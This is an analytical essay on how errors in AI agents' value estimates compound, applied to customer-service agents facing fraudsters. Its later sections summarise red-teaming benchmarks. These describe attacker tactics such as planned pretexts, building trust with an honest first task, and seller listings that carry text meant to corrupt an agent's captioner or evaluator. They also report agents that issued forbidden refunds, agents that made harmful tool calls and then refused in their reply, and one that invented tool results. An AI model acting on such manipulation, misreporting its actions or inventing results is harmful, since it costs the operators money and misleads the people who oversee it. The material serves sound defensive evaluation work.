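Each round multiplies the old error by γ and adds a fitting error of up to δ, so the total error settles at no more than δ/(1 − γ). A policy that chooses the actions with the highest estimated values can then have a return below the optimum by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times that total error. At γ = 0.9 the two factors are 10 and 18, so a fitting error of 1 can lower the return by up to 180. If the procedure converges, Munos gives a tighter bound of 2/(1 − γ) times the largest Bellman residual, which is a factor of 20.

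Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010) found that errors in recent rounds matter most, because fewer rounds have followed to shrink them. At γ = 0.9, an error from ten rounds ago has shrunk by about 65 per cent.

The bound depends only on the size of the fitting errors, which can grow without limit. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, discuss two earlier counterexamples with finitely many states and exact backups, where the estimates diverged even though the function class could represent the correct values perfectly. The class must also be able to represent the result of backing up any function in it. Munos and Szepesvári call the worst shortfall the inherent Bellman error, which is infinite in both counterexamples.

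A second weakness is that δ has to hold in every state. Munos (2003) pointed out in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* that most learning methods minimise an average squared error over the training data. The three-order claim contributes little to that average, even though its error of 50 is the largest at its stage.

### Concentrability

To get from an average error to a guarantee, one needs to know how much more often the agent could visit a state in use than in the training data. Write ρ(y) for the share of the training data at state y, and ν for the distribution of starting states. Munos defines

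c(m) = max over policies π₁, …, πₘ and states y of [probability of being in y after m steps from ν] / ρ(y)

and combines these ratios into a concentration coefficient, now usually called a concentrability coefficient:

C(ν, ρ) = (1 − γ)² Σₘ≥₁ m γᵐ⁻¹ c(m)

If δ is now the root-mean-square fitting error on the training distribution, the root-mean-square loss of the policy is eventually at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² × √C × δ. The coefficient C is 1 when the future states the agent could reach are distributed like the training data. If the training data and starting states are both uniform over N states, C reaches N when some policy sends every state to the same state. An adversary who can steer any conversation to one subject comes close to this worst case.

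In a University of Washington lecture on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson uses a simpler form of the coefficient, calculated separately for each step. It is the largest ratio between how often any policy reaches a state and action at that step and how often that pair appears in the data. For the three-order claim, the adversary's frequency is 1 and the benign frequency is 0.001, so the ratio is 1/0.001 = 1,000. Multiplying the average error of 0.0405 at the start by 1,000 gives back 40.5.

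Both definitions take the maximum over the agent's own policies, with the environment fixed. Applying them to an adversary means extending the maximum to cover what the customer might do as well. This can make the coefficient much larger. An agent that never brings up other orders would rarely reach the three-order claim on its own, but the customer can bring them up at any time.

A bound based on the largest ratio can be too pessimistic. Farahmand and colleagues show that the loss depends on the average squared ratio instead. Suppose the adversary reaches the three-order claim in only one attempt in ten and an ordinary claim otherwise. The largest ratio is 100, but the average squared ratio over the training data is about 10.8. Multiplying its square root, 3.3, by the root-mean-square error in training, 1.58, limits the average error at that stage to 5.2, close to the actual 5. When the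 adversary succeeds every time, the same calculation gives 31.6 × 1.58 = 50, which equals the actual error.

Some guarantees only require the data to cover the situations the best policy would encounter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this condition, single-policy concentrability, is necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed data set. The number of samples needed is proportional to the concentrability coefficient, so a coefficient of 1,000 requires 1,000 times as many conversations as a coefficient of 1. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than the policy that collected the data.

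The choice of learning algorithm also determines which coefficient matters. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares methods that switch completely to each new policy with a conservative method that mixes in a little of it. The conservative method's guarantee depends only on coverage of the best policy, so it can be arbitrarily better. But reaching an accuracy of δ can take a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ², compared with log(1/δ) for the usual method. Scherrer adds that a suitable training distribution can always make the best policy's coefficient finite. In the refund case, the operator could start many training conversations at a three-order claim.

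None of this detects the false claim if the state includes only what the agent can see. Honest customers and fraudsters write the same message, so the ratio for that state is 1 and coverage looks perfect. If the state also includes whether the claim is true, the ratio for false claims is infinite because they never appear in training. An operator can compute the first ratio from the logs, but to find the second they have to think of something the logs don't record.

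### How choosing the highest estimate favours errors

The errors so far have been fixed in advance, but the agent adds to them by picking the option with the highest estimate. It tends to pick an overestimated option, because an option can rank first by being good or because its error happens to be high. Suppose ten options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With 100 options, the highest averages about 2.5.

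Taking the maximum of noisy value estimates tends to select an overestimate. This maximisation bias accumulates through backups. Suppose every state offers ten options, each truly worth 0, and their estimates carry fresh standard normal noise at each backup. Each backup then adds 1.54 on average, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the estimate settles around 15.4 instead of 0. Munos and Szepesvári cite the same bias as the reason their method needs somewhat more samples than ordinary regression.

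An agent can avoid much of the bias by picking an option with one set of data and valuing it with another, as double Q-learning does. The option's error in the second set is then independent of the luck that made it look best in the first.

In the ten-option example, the agent gets less than it estimated but loses nothing by its choice, since all the options are equally good. Noise does more harm when an adversary can search for the agent's mistakes, because that search adds a second maximization to the agent's own maximization over its options. Suppose checking a certain kind of claim is truly better than trusting it by 3, and the agent's estimate of the difference has unit noise that varies independently with the wording. The agent would wrongly prefer trusting for about one wording in 740, so a fraudster who keeps trying new wordings will find one after about 740 attempts on average.

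More data helps against this kind of search. Four times as many conversations would halve the noise, and the chance that a given wording works would fall to about one in a billion. In practice, a neural network's errors are not independent, so one mistake may cover many similar wordings. A user who falsely claims that a parcel is missing doesn't need to search, because the most ordinary wording works.

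### Options that the data never tried

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of records, and the agent can't try anything new. Suppose the shop's human staff handled claims in the past and always checked orders above 500 euros. The records contain many quick refunds on cheap orders, worth 10 each, and none on expensive ones. A network trained on them may well extrapolate and assign a value of 10 to a quick refund on an expensive order, compared with 8 for checking. A backup that takes the highest value will use the 10.

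The agent has no evidence for that number but passes it on to earlier states, so the estimate for a new chat about an expensive order rises from 6.48 to 8.1. An agent that learned by dealing with customers would pay some of these claims, meet a fraud sooner or later and revise its estimate. The offline agent repeats the backup on the same records, so nothing corrects the estimate. This is extrapolation error, and maximisation bias makes it worse, because the agent is most likely to choose the untested options that the network overrates most. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also notes that when an agent improves its policy offline, the estimates used at the end of a backup tend to be too optimistic.

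Options are often missing from the data because they were dangerous. The staff checked expensive orders because fraudsters target them, so the data contain no record of the fraud those checks prevented. The usual remedy is pessimistic learning, which lowers the estimated value of options with little data.

### Good features are not enough

A better description of each state does not always solve the problem, as Wang, Foster and Kakade showed in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020). Suppose d numerical features describe each state and action, and a weighted sum of them gives the exact value of every policy. Suppose also that the training data vary well in all d directions, which would normally be enough for ordinary regression. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), an agent may still need on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples for a task of H steps,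 or about ten billion samples with 20 features and ten steps.

Suppose the states that follow the training examples lie outside the range of the data, and extrapolating to them doubles any error in the fitted weights. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error grows by a factor of 1.8 per backup, so an error of 0.1 becomes about 36 after ten backups. This can happen even when the data cover all the features, because the agent needs data from the states it will pass through. Theorists therefore assume concentrability, which requires such data, instead of feature coverage alone. The bound describes the hardest problems of this kind, so a typical task may be easier.

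Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, found that an agent can have accurate value estimates and still be unable to identify good actions. They gave the agent only four candidate value functions, one of them correct, and data that covered the best policy. They also assumed that the class of candidate functions could represent every backup, which rules out the divergence that Munos and Szepesvári discuss. The agent could still need an arbitrarily large amount of data to find a good policy.

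In one construction, the agent first picks one of two actions, which lead through a large group of intermediate states to situation A or situation B. The best final action gives a reward of 1 in both, so every intermediate state has the same value. The data contain only one final action, which is the best one in B. In A, the best action is one of two others that never appear in the data. The agent therefore needs to reach B, but it can't tell from the equal values which first action leads there. It can find out by detecting a small difference Δ in the immediate rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or by matching up the intermediate states, which takes a number of samples that grows with the square root of the number of states.

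Liu and colleagues split the total loss into estimation error and decision complexity, which measures how hard it is to find one policy that does well in every environment consistent with the data. The refund agent has both problems. It could learn that an expert would earn 8 from a three-order claim without learning how the expert avoids paying twice.

### When planning helps

Before acting, some agents use a model of the environment to simulate several steps, then estimate the value of the state they reach. This corrects a bad estimate if the simulation continues past the misjudged state and predicts the later events correctly. An agent that simulated the three-order claim through to payment would see the double refund and replace its estimate of 8 with −42.

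Simulating more steps before using the value estimate also reduces the estimate's weight. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* shows that this weight shrinks exponentially with the number of simulated steps. At γ = 0.9, an error of 50 in the estimate contributes 40.5 after two steps and 6.1 after 20.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) points out that models learned from fixed data are not accurate everywhere, so applying them repeatedly compounds the error. If a model misplaces 5 per cent of the probability at each step, Lobel and Parr's result guarantees only a 36 per cent overlap between its predictions and reality after 20 steps. Looking ahead 20 steps is worthwhile only if the model is more reliable than the value estimate it replaces.

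Planning can also lead the agent to a bad estimate. If a planner compares 1,000 simulated outcomes of equal true value, and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1, it will pick an outcome that it overrates by about 3.2 on average. A deeper or wider search examines more outcomes, which gives the planner more chances to pick an overestimate. The tree search for web agents described earlier has this risk because it chooses where to continue by estimated score.

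For the false claim, the result depends on the simulated customers. If the planner learned its customer model from honest people, every simulated refund goes to someone whose parcel is missing, so a longer search still returns 10. If the model includes customers who lie, one step of lookahead is enough to find the −100.

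## Customer-service agents with honest, difficult and dishonest customers

A shop that deploys a language-model agent usually has a test score for it, often from τ-bench or a similar test, but no value function it can inspect and no model of lying customers to plan with.

In a τ-bench task, one language model plays a customer who has a goal, some constraints and a few facts such as an order number. The agent under test has a written policy, a set of software tools and a database of orders or flights. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. A program then compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced, and searches the agent's replies for any information the customer needed. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

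With rewards of 1 and 0 and no discounting, the success rate over N conversations is an average return:

success rate = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N ≈ Vπ(start of a conversation)

This is the operator's value estimate for deploying the agent. The studies below show how much it changes with different customers. None of them measured the agent's own estimates of its options, so we are inferring that those estimates fail in the same way. A language model might instead pay a fraudster because it follows instructions too readily or has lost track of the policy.

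### Replacing the simulated customer with a person

Zhou and colleagues, whose agent did up to 14 points better with simulated customers than with people, also compared how the two groups write. Short messages made up 29 per cent of people's turns but only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6 per cent of its turns, twice the human rate, and changed approach in 19.1 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for people.

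Zhou and colleagues tried to improve the simulator by giving GPT-5-mini a persona based on what they had learned about real customers. On 50 tasks, some of its habits became more like people's, but its average error in predicting the agent's success rate, with tasks grouped by difficulty, rose from 18 to 29 points. The automatic check adds further errors, since people judged that a third of the conversations that passed it had failed or only partly succeeded.

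An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. *Lost in Simulation* kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulator. The success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore report a gain of almost nine points by changing only the simulator.

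The same study had people play the customer in 18 retail tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, which ranged from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had completed in all five. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, close to its 50 per cent average across the six levels in simulation. But the errors at individual levels were large and partly cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five simulated runs. The average gap, ignoring its direction, was 15.1 points.

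Luck explains some of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent that completes a task 20 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some tasks in the bottom group were easier than they looked. Luck doesn't explain the drop from 60 to 39 per cent well, because repeating those tasks should raise their score towards the overall average of about 68 per cent.

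The agent also served some honest people worse than others. It succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

### Honest customers who are hard to serve

Shim and colleagues tested five models against the four difficult behaviours described earlier: asking for services the agent can't provide, digressing, losing patience and sending incomplete messages. They ran 157 τ-bench tasks four times each. They left out eight tasks whose correct outcome is a transfer to a human, because agents transferred difficult customers far too often. The table gives success rates in per cent.

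| Agent model | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Digressive | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Digression reduced every model's performance the most. Shim and colleagues also ran the agents on MultiWOZ, a set of booking tasks for trains, taxis, hotels and restaurants. Across both benchmarks, digressive customers lowered success rates by an average of 29.1 per cent relative to cooperative customers. These models are older and mostly small, so their absolute success rates are a poor guide to how current agents would perform. The losses varied too much between models for size alone to explain them.

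Each agent had 30 steps to finish, which was part of the problem. Customers complained if the agent ignored their small talk, and agents apologized more to angry customers, both of which used up steps. When customers asked for something unavailable, some agents fetched the same tool documentation repeatedly, while Qwen3-235B more often invented results for tool calls it had never made.

Two difficult behaviours together can also lower an agent's success rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. On τ-bench, impatience alone lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success rate by 0.4 points and digression alone lowered it by 6. With customers who were both impatient and digressive, it fell by 11.7 points, to 33.8 per cent. An operator who tests one difficult behaviour at a time could miss this combined effect.

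Shim and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on successful MultiWOZ dialogues. One version learned only from dialogues with cooperative customers. A second learned from equal shares of the four difficult behaviours, and a third had extra dialogues with incomplete messages.

| Training dialogues | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Digressive | Impatient | Incomplete messages | Average |
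|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative only | 91.6 | 61.2 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| Equal mix of behaviours | 93.5 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 78.4 | 86.9 |
| More incomplete messages | 91.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 82.3 | 86.6 |

A developer who tested the first version on cooperative customers would have measured a success rate of 91.6 per cent, 30 points higher than its rate with customers who asked for unavailable services. Training on cooperative dialogues also made some faults more common, including repeated documentation calls and invented tool parameters. The equal mix raised the average by 8.1 points without reducing success with cooperative customers. These results come from one small model on one benchmark, and the same simulator generated the customers for both training and testing.

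Difficult customers mostly change which states the agent encounters, so more varied data helps with them, but these dialogues contain no dishonest customers.

### Customers who want what the policy forbids

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop with 33 tools and a written policy. Each of its 17 families of scenarios contains an attack, whose goal the policy explicitly forbids, and at least one similar request from an honest customer. In one family, the attacker wants a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval, while the honest customer wants a refund paid to a gift card already on the account.

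GPT-5.6 Sol plays the attacker. It never sees the policy or the agent's tools, and it adapts to the agent's replies. If the scenario has an outcome the policy allows, the attacker asks for it after running out of other approaches, and cooperates. The agent handles the attack safely only if it never uses a forbidden tool and leaves the database in the correct final state.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared an attacker that had only a goal and some facts with one that also had a prepared story and plan. In a further test, the customer first completed an unrelated honest task in the same conversation. The table gives the percentage of attacks in which the agent failed.

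| Agent model | Attacker without a plan | Attacker with a plan | Attacker with a plan, after an honest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8 | 28.2 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3 | 33.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2 | 35.9 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0 | 42.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8 | 47.1 | 63.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 22.9 | 48.4 | 63.7 |

Giving the attacker a plan nearly doubled the average failure rate, from 20 to 39 per cent. It also changed the models' safety ranking, with DeepSeek-V3.2 falling from second to fourth. An operator who compared models using only the attacker without a plan could therefore have chosen one that was less safe against an attacker with a plan.

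An honest task beforehand raised the average by a further 17 points. Longer conversations do not seem to be the cause. For two of the models, Hashemi Rad and colleagues left out the honest task and spread the attack over more turns, so that the conversation was about as long. The failure rate was 39.9 per cent, compared with 57.2 per cent after an honest task. Resending the agent the policy just before the attack did not help the two models they tested this on.

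They attribute the increase to trust built up during the first task. If so, the agents may be assuming that a customer whose first request was genuine will probably make a genuine second one. This assumption works well with honest customers, and an agent that has met only honest customers has no reason to doubt it. But a fraudster can easily make a genuine first request. This explanation remains a guess, because no one has measured what the agents inferred about the customer.

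The failure rates include more than successful fraud, because an agent also fails if it resists the attack but then refuses the permitted request or carries it out wrongly. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also had to discard some conversations because GPT-5.6 Sol refused to play the attacker. Real fraudsters do not refuse, and they may use approaches outside the 17 families.

### Banking fraud and stronger attacks

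*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four agents in a simulated bank with 17 tools for the agent and 698 internal policy documents. The agents faced 107 attacks covering ten kinds of fraud, plus longer, multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5 per cent of the attacks safely, Nemotron-3 Ultra 57.9 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 53.3 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B 49.5 per cent.

The category closest to refund fraud is first-party fraud, in which customers dispute payments or claim reimbursements that their own account records contradict. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled seven of the nine cases safely, but the other three agents handled four, three and two. Money-mule cases, in which someone moves money for criminals, were the hardest, and no agent handled more than two of those nine safely.

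In these runs, the search tool gave the agent exactly the policy documents it needed. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them among all 698, its score fell from 64.5 to 51.0 per cent. A real bank's agent would also have to find the right documents, so the 64.5 per cent figure is probably too favourable.

The results are preliminary. Pai and Xian ran each attack once, and GPT-5.4 Nano both played the caller and graded the transcript. They warn that a grader that reads only the transcript can pass an agent that took a forbidden action. They plan to add a program that checks the tool calls and the database.

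In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) already check the resulting state of the environment. Their benchmark covers 14 fields of work, including customer service, and pairs language models with the software frameworks that run them as agents. When the user was the attacker, attacks on customer-service agents succeeded 27.6 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, 40.3 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro in Google's Agent Development Kit, and 75.5 per cent against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw. The same agents completed 77.7, 91.3 and 83.8 per cent, respectively, of a separate set of harmless customer-service tasks.

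Scores on the harmless tasks would not have shown which agent was safest. The agent that resisted the most attacks completed the fewest harmless tasks, and the agent that gave in most often completed the second most. Across all their agents, Chen and colleagues found hardly any relationship between completing harmless tasks and resisting attacks. The framework also affected how often attacks succeeded. Over all 14 fields, attacks by users succeeded against GPT-5.2 58.8 per cent of the time in OpenAI's framework and 38.6 per cent in OpenClaw.

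These attacks were stronger than a random sample of hostile requests. An automated attacker improved each one over up to ten rounds against a different agent, and the benchmark kept attacks that had worked. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the same malicious goals without the improved attacks, almost all refused. A developer who tested only blunt requests would therefore have measured an attack success rate near zero.

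They also noticed that agents in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often carried out a harmful tool call and then refused the request in their reply. A shop that reviewed only the messages would count those conversations as successes, even though the agent had already paid out the money.

### One agent with two kinds of attacker

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, used τ-bench to compare a simple simulated customer with a strategic one. To select tasks, they ran an agent that had not been given the airline's policy on the 50 airline tasks and noted where it took actions that were not in the correct solution. After checking these cases by hand, they kept 20 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids.

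The simple simulated customer got GPT-4o, acting as the agent, to take the forbidden action in 42.5 per cent of trials. The strategic customer, who knew the policy and planned around it, succeeded in 70.0 per cent. The agent, its policy and the forbidden goals were the same, so the 27.5-point difference came from the customer's behaviour. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the action the customer wanted, so the agent could fail its task through some other mistake without the attack succeeding.

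Real fraudsters can try again. Nakash and colleagues ran each task four times and calculated the chance of at least one success in several attempts. With the strategic customer, that chance rose from 70.0 per cent in one attempt to 79.2 per cent in two and 83.8 per cent in three. If every attempt had an independent 70 per cent chance, at least one of two would succeed 91 per cent of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that some tasks almost always worked for the attacker and others rarely did. A fraudster who learns which requests work can beat the 70 per cent average by making only those.

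They also added a rule to 30 retail tasks requiring the agent to authenticate the customer before any sensitive action. The strategic customer got past this rule in 6.7 per cent of trials against GPT-4o and up to 46.7 per cent against Qwen2.5-70B. The agents are now old, and 20 airline tasks are too few for precise rates. But the difference between the two customers is in the same direction as the one Hashemi Rad and colleagues found with newer models in 2026.

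### Why refunds are hard to police

If an agent should never close customer accounts, the operator can remove the tool for closing them. A shop can't do this with refunds, because issuing them is part of the agent's job. The tool call that refunds an order looks the same whether the parcel was lost or the customer received it.

Sometimes the database shows whether a request is legitimate. If the policy allows refunds only to the original payment card, a program can compare the two card numbers and block the refund if they differ. In other cases the evidence is in the conversation. Pai and Xian describe a customer who asks to move money between two accounts in their own name. The transfer is routine unless the customer has already admitted that the money belongs to someone else. An agent that looks only at the latest message will treat the request the same way in both cases.

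In the refund example, neither the database nor the conversation shows whether the parcel arrived. The benchmarks mostly avoid such cases because grading requires a correct answer for every conversation. In TACT-Bench, every attack breaks a stated rule. FraudBench lists the evidence available to the agent in each case, and the airline tasks that Nakash and colleagues selected all involve forbidden actions. These tests measure whether an agent follows rules under pressure. An agent could pass all of them and still lose money on false claims if its policy lets it give refunds based only on the customer's word.

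A test of that weakness would need pairs of identical conversations, one with an honest customer and one with a fraudster. No agent could get both right by reading the transcript. The test would have to either state what share of customers are fraudsters and score the agent by its average payoff, or report the results for honest customers and fraudsters separately.

### What fraud prevention costs honest customers

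An agent that refuses every request would stop all fraud but help no one. A test that contains only attacks can't show how often an agent fails honest customers. Pai and Xian plan to measure this by matching attacks with legitimate customers and counting how many of those customers the agent serves without an unnecessary refusal or transfer. Their current release includes no legitimate customers, so a bank can't tell from the 64.5 per cent score how many genuine payments the agent would block. They predict that more cautious agents will stop more attacks but serve honest customers less well, though they have not yet tested this.

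Hashemi Rad and colleagues have some data on it. Their score, Paired Selective Trustworthiness (PST), gives credit for refusing an attack only to the extent that the agent also serves the matching honest customers:

PST = average over attacks of (r × c)

Here r is 1 if the agent explicitly refuses the forbidden request and handles the attack safely, and 0 otherwise. The other factor, c, is the share of the matching honest tasks that the agent completes. Because the two are multiplied, an agent scores 0 if it refuses everyone or gives everyone what they ask for. If an agent refuses 70 per cent of attacks and completes 90 per cent of the honest tasks in every scenario, it scores 63 per cent.

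They used the score to compare two defences that inspect each tool call before it changes the database. Tool-Guard is a program that uses fixed rules to check the call against the shop's records. Policy-Guard is a second language model that reads the policy and the whole conversation, then blocks or allows the call. The results below are averages over the six models in the table above, for the planned attack with no honest task before it.

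| Defence | Attacks that ended in failure | PST | Honest tasks completed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 54.7% | 93% |
| Tool-Guard | 30.9% | 63.3% | 95% |
| Policy-Guard | 29.9% | 56.8% | 84% |

The last column is each model's PST divided by its refusal rate, averaged across models. It estimates how often the agent completed the honest counterparts of the attacks it refused. Policy-Guard stopped slightly more attacks than Tool-Guard, but it seems to have lowered this completion rate by about nine points, while Tool-Guard did not measurably lower it.

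Suppose, as in the refund example, that each attack Policy-Guard stops saves 100 and each honest customer it turns away costs 10. It prevents about 9.4 failures per 100 attacks and loses about 9 honest tasks per 100 honest customers, so it would be worth using only if more than about 9 per cent of customers were fraudsters. That threshold is far above the 1.96 per cent at which checking every claim becomes worthwhile, because Policy-Guard still lets through most of the attacks that succeed without it.

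This calculation is rough because it counts every prevented failure as a prevented fraud, although some failures were unfinished legitimate requests. It also assumes that all honest customers make requests resembling an attack. Most honest customers in a real shop would not, so the loss per honest customer would be smaller and the break-even share lower.

Tool-Guard works only when the records contain the information needed for the decision. If the refund agent's policy forbids refunds to a new card, fixed rules can enforce that with little inconvenience to honest customers. But fixed rules can't be used to check whether a parcel arrived unless the shop first collects evidence, such as the courier's proof of delivery, and honest customers have to wait while it does.

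### Two public failures

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young adults in the United States, on Twitter in March 2016, and took it offline after users got it to post offensive messages. In *Learning from Tay's Introduction* (2016), Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote that the company had built in filters, run user studies with diverse groups and tested the bot under many conditions. Microsoft's earlier chatbot in China, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users. According to Lee, a coordinated attack within Tay's first 24 hours exploited a weakness that Microsoft had overlooked.

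Tay fits the pattern of a system that worked well with its users during development and badly with people who set out to make it fail. But it was built to entertain, and it did not pay refunds or have a customer database. Microsoft did not publish how many users attacked Tay or how many attempts failed, so we cannot calculate the share of users who were adversaries or the attack success rate. We also cannot tell from this case whether more testing with hostile users would have found the weakness in time.

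Anthropic's lunchroom shop, Project Vend, is closer to the refund agent because the model could give away real money. Anthropic's 2025 account describes the discount codes, the tungsten cubes sold at a loss, and an employee who questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. The model announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that its training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. The refund agent raises the same concern, but Anthropic did not test this explanation by running the shop with a differently trained model.

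The staff knew that the shop was an experiment, and many enjoyed seeing what they could get. They may have pushed harder than ordinary shoppers would, but less hard than people who depend on fraud for their income. The shop's losses therefore can't be scaled up to predict what another business would lose.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase in which the shop had newer models and better tools. Anthropic also told the model to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Customers got more realistic quotes, but they paid more and waited longer.

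## Attacks on the value estimate itself

The fraudsters described so far exploited errors already present in the agent's value estimates, either by making a claim that the agent overrated or by telling an ordinary lie that its training had not prepared it for. An adversary can also introduce new errors. At decision time, the adversary can plant something in the material the agent scores so that a bad option gets a high score. During learning, the adversary can supply false rewards, which create errors that remain in the agent's estimates after the attack ends.

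### How a web agent scores its options

The tree search for web agents described earlier relies on a value function, a prompted language model that scores each state. Koh and colleagues have the model give a verdict, which counts as 1 if the task is complete, 0.5 if the agent is on the way to completing it, and 0 if it has failed. The program collects 20 verdicts and averages them:

score = (number of "complete" + 0.5 × number of "on the way") / 20

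Eight "complete" verdicts and six "on the way" give a score of 0.55.

On 200 VisualWebArena tasks with no attacker, the agent succeeded 24.5 per cent of the time without search. Search raised this to 28.5 per cent with one verdict per state and to 37.0 per cent with 20 verdicts. When Koh and colleagues replaced the verdicts with the benchmark's own success signal, the agent reached 43.5 per cent, so the value function was still making mistakes that lowered the success rate.

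Averaging works because the errors in separate verdicts differ. Text planted on the page could push all 20 verdicts in the same direction, and averaging would not remove that error.

Koh and colleagues suggest also using the value function to block actions that the agent can't undo, such as placing an order. Issuing a refund is another such action. If the value function decides which refunds to block, an adversary has more to gain by corrupting it.

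### Tracing an attack through an agent

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) wrote 200 tasks on VisualWebArena to test such agents against an adversary. In each task, the agent works for an honest user. The adversary is another user of the site, such as a seller, who can change only their own listing. The adversary wants the agent to report something false about a product, or to do something its user did not ask for, such as adding the seller's item to the cart. A program checks the agent's answer and the final state of the site to determine whether the adversary succeeded.

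To find out where an attack gets through, Wu and colleagues draw the agent as a graph. The nodes are its components. A captioner describes images in words, a policy model proposes actions, and some agents add an evaluator or a value function. An arrow e links two components when one passes its output c to the other. Each arrow has a weight:

λ(e) = E[A(c)]

A(c) is 1 if a later component that faithfully followed the output would achieve the adversary's goal, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 80 per cent of captions carry the adversary's message and the policy model acts on half of those. The arrow out of the captioner then has a weight of 0.8, and the arrow out of the policy model 0.4. If the weight drops across a component, that component filters out some of the attack. Each weight depends only on the components before it, so researchers can reuse it when they change later components.

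In the agent without an evaluator or value function, 92 per cent of captions carried the adversary's message, but the attack succeeded only 31 per cent of the time. The policy model had therefore ignored about two thirds of the corrupted captions. Wu and colleagues then gave one agent a value function, which chose among up to three proposed actions. They gave another an evaluator, which read the whole attempt and either accepted it or wrote advice for a second attempt. The table gives attack success rates.

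| What the adversary could influence | With a value function | With an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model only | 26% | 25% |
| Policy model and second component | 38% | 36% |
| Second component only | 8% | 8% |

The attack succeeded in 31 per cent of runs without a second component. Adding one lowered that rate when the adversary could not reach the component and raised it when the adversary could. A clean evaluator accepted harmful first attempts in 18 per cent of runs, and second attempts added another 7 per cent, for a total of 25 per cent. A compromised evaluator accepted harmful first attempts in 21 per cent of runs. It also rejected some harmless attempts and wrote advice that served the adversary, and second attempts then added 15 per cent, for a total of 36 per cent.

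A compromised value function could cause harm even when the policy model was clean. A clean policy model rarely ranks the adversary's action first, but the search draws several different actions from it, and a compromised value function can give an unlikely one the highest score. As with maximisation bias, considering more options makes an error more likely to decide the outcome.

In these tests, "clean" meant that Wu and colleagues gave the value function an uncorrupted caption while the policy model received a corrupted one. The 26 per cent figure therefore applies to agents whose value function reads something the adversary can't change, and doesn't show that the value function can detect an attack. If both components read the same page, as they would in a simple design, the 38 per cent figure applies.

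Suppose a fraction q of attacks influence the value function as well as the policy model. The attack success rate is then 26 + 12q per cent, which is below 31 per cent only if q is less than about 0.42. For the evaluator, the limit on q is about 0.55. An adversary who knows about the second component will try to influence it every time, so q will be close to 1 wherever this is possible.

These limits are rough, because a difference of five percentage points is only ten of the 200 tasks. The agents used GPT-4o, which is now old, and they started on the page with the altered listing. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a current agent would come across such a listing and fall for it.

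Wu and colleagues also tried several defences. Instructions to ignore suspicious content did not help, and rewording the untrusted text lowered the attack success rate only to 27.5 per cent. The rate fell close to zero when GPT-4o described each image separately and its description overrode any text that disagreed. But an adversary could instead attack GPT-4o's descriptions, which an earlier test had given a weight of 0.38, so this defence guarantees only that an adaptive adversary succeeds at most 38 per cent of the time.

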